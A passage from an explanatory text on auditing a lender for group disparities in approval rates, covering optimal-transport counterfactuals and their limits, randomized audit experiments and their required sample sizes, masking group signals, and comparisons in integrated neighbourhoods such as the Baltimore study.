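Changing only one input can produce an unrealistic person. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who imagines himself as a woman who is 190 centimeters tall and weighs 85 kilograms. The paper suggests changing the other characteristics as well, so that the result is typical of the other group.

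Their method relies on a coupling, a plan that pairs all of one group with all of the other, splitting people's weight where the groups differ in size. Optimal transport chooses the coupling with the lowest total cost, often the average squared distance between partners. With income as the only covariate, this means pairing people by rank. If incomes are continuous, the counterpart of a group 1 applicant with income x has the income

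T(x) = F₀⁻¹(F₁(x)),

where F₁ and F₀ give the share of each group with incomes at or below a given level. An applicant at the 40th percentile of group 1 is paired with someone at the 40th percentile of group 0.

Everyone has a counterpart under this definition, even when the groups share no incomes. In the variant, the coupling would pair about 182 of the 1,800 low-income applicants with middle-income members of group 0 and the other 1,618 with high-income members. Most of the comparisons would then be between an approval rate of 30% and one of 92%. Because the coupling includes every member of both groups, the average gap over the pairs always equals the raw gap, which is 56.2 points here. Transport can show where in the income ranking the gap is largest, but it cannot adjust the average for income.

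Two people with the same rank are similar in a different sense from two people with the same income. Comparing people by rank makes sense if group membership itself lowered people's incomes without changing their order, perhaps because employers pay everyone in group 1 less. De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the same counterparts as some causal models, including linear ones in which group membership shifts the other characteristics by fixed amounts. If group membership also changes people's order, the counterparts will be wrong, and an analyst cannot tell from the income data whether it does. A lender could also reasonably object that repaying a loan depends on an applicant's income rather than their rank within a group. With several covariates, the pairs depend on how the analyst measures distance, as they do in ordinary matching.

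### Collecting new data

If people make the decisions, an auditor can run a randomized experiment on those people. Gao and colleagues summarize two well-known hiring experiments. The 2004 study of White-sounding and Black-sounding names mentioned earlier found a callback gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers.

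The variant's auditor would need more invented applications to detect a smaller gap. If the lender would approve 38% of low-income applicants from group 0 and 30% of those from group 1, the auditor would need about 550 applications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. However, a fictitious borrower has no credit history, and false statements on a loan application can be illegal, so the test may have to stop at the first inquiry, where it could not detect unequal treatment at later stages.

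A cooperating lender could instead hide names and other signs of group membership on a random half of group 1's real applications. A higher approval rate on the masked files would show that those signs were hurting applicants, and the auditor would not need anyone from group 0. But masking would work badly in the variant, where every low-income applicant belongs to group 1, because a loan officer who knew this could infer such an applicant's group from their income.

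The auditor can also look for places where the groups live in similar conditions. For the study Exploring Health Disparities in Integrated Communities, Thomas LaVeist and colleagues surveyed Black and White adults in a low-income, racially integrated part of southwest Baltimore. In *Place, Not Race* (2011), they reported that several disparities found in national data were much smaller or absent there, including those in high blood pressure, diabetes, obesity among women and use of health services.

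LaVeist and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that differences in where people live explain a meaningful part of the national disparities. But the area's White residents smoked more than their Black neighbors and had worse health than White people nationally, so their poor health could narrow a disparity even if Black residents were no healthier than Black people nationally.

For the variant, the auditor could similarly sample applications from branches in areas where both groups have low incomes. Applications from low-income members of group 0 would supply the missing approval rate for those branches. The auditor would still need to check whether those branches follow the same lending rules as the ones that handled the original 1,800 applications.
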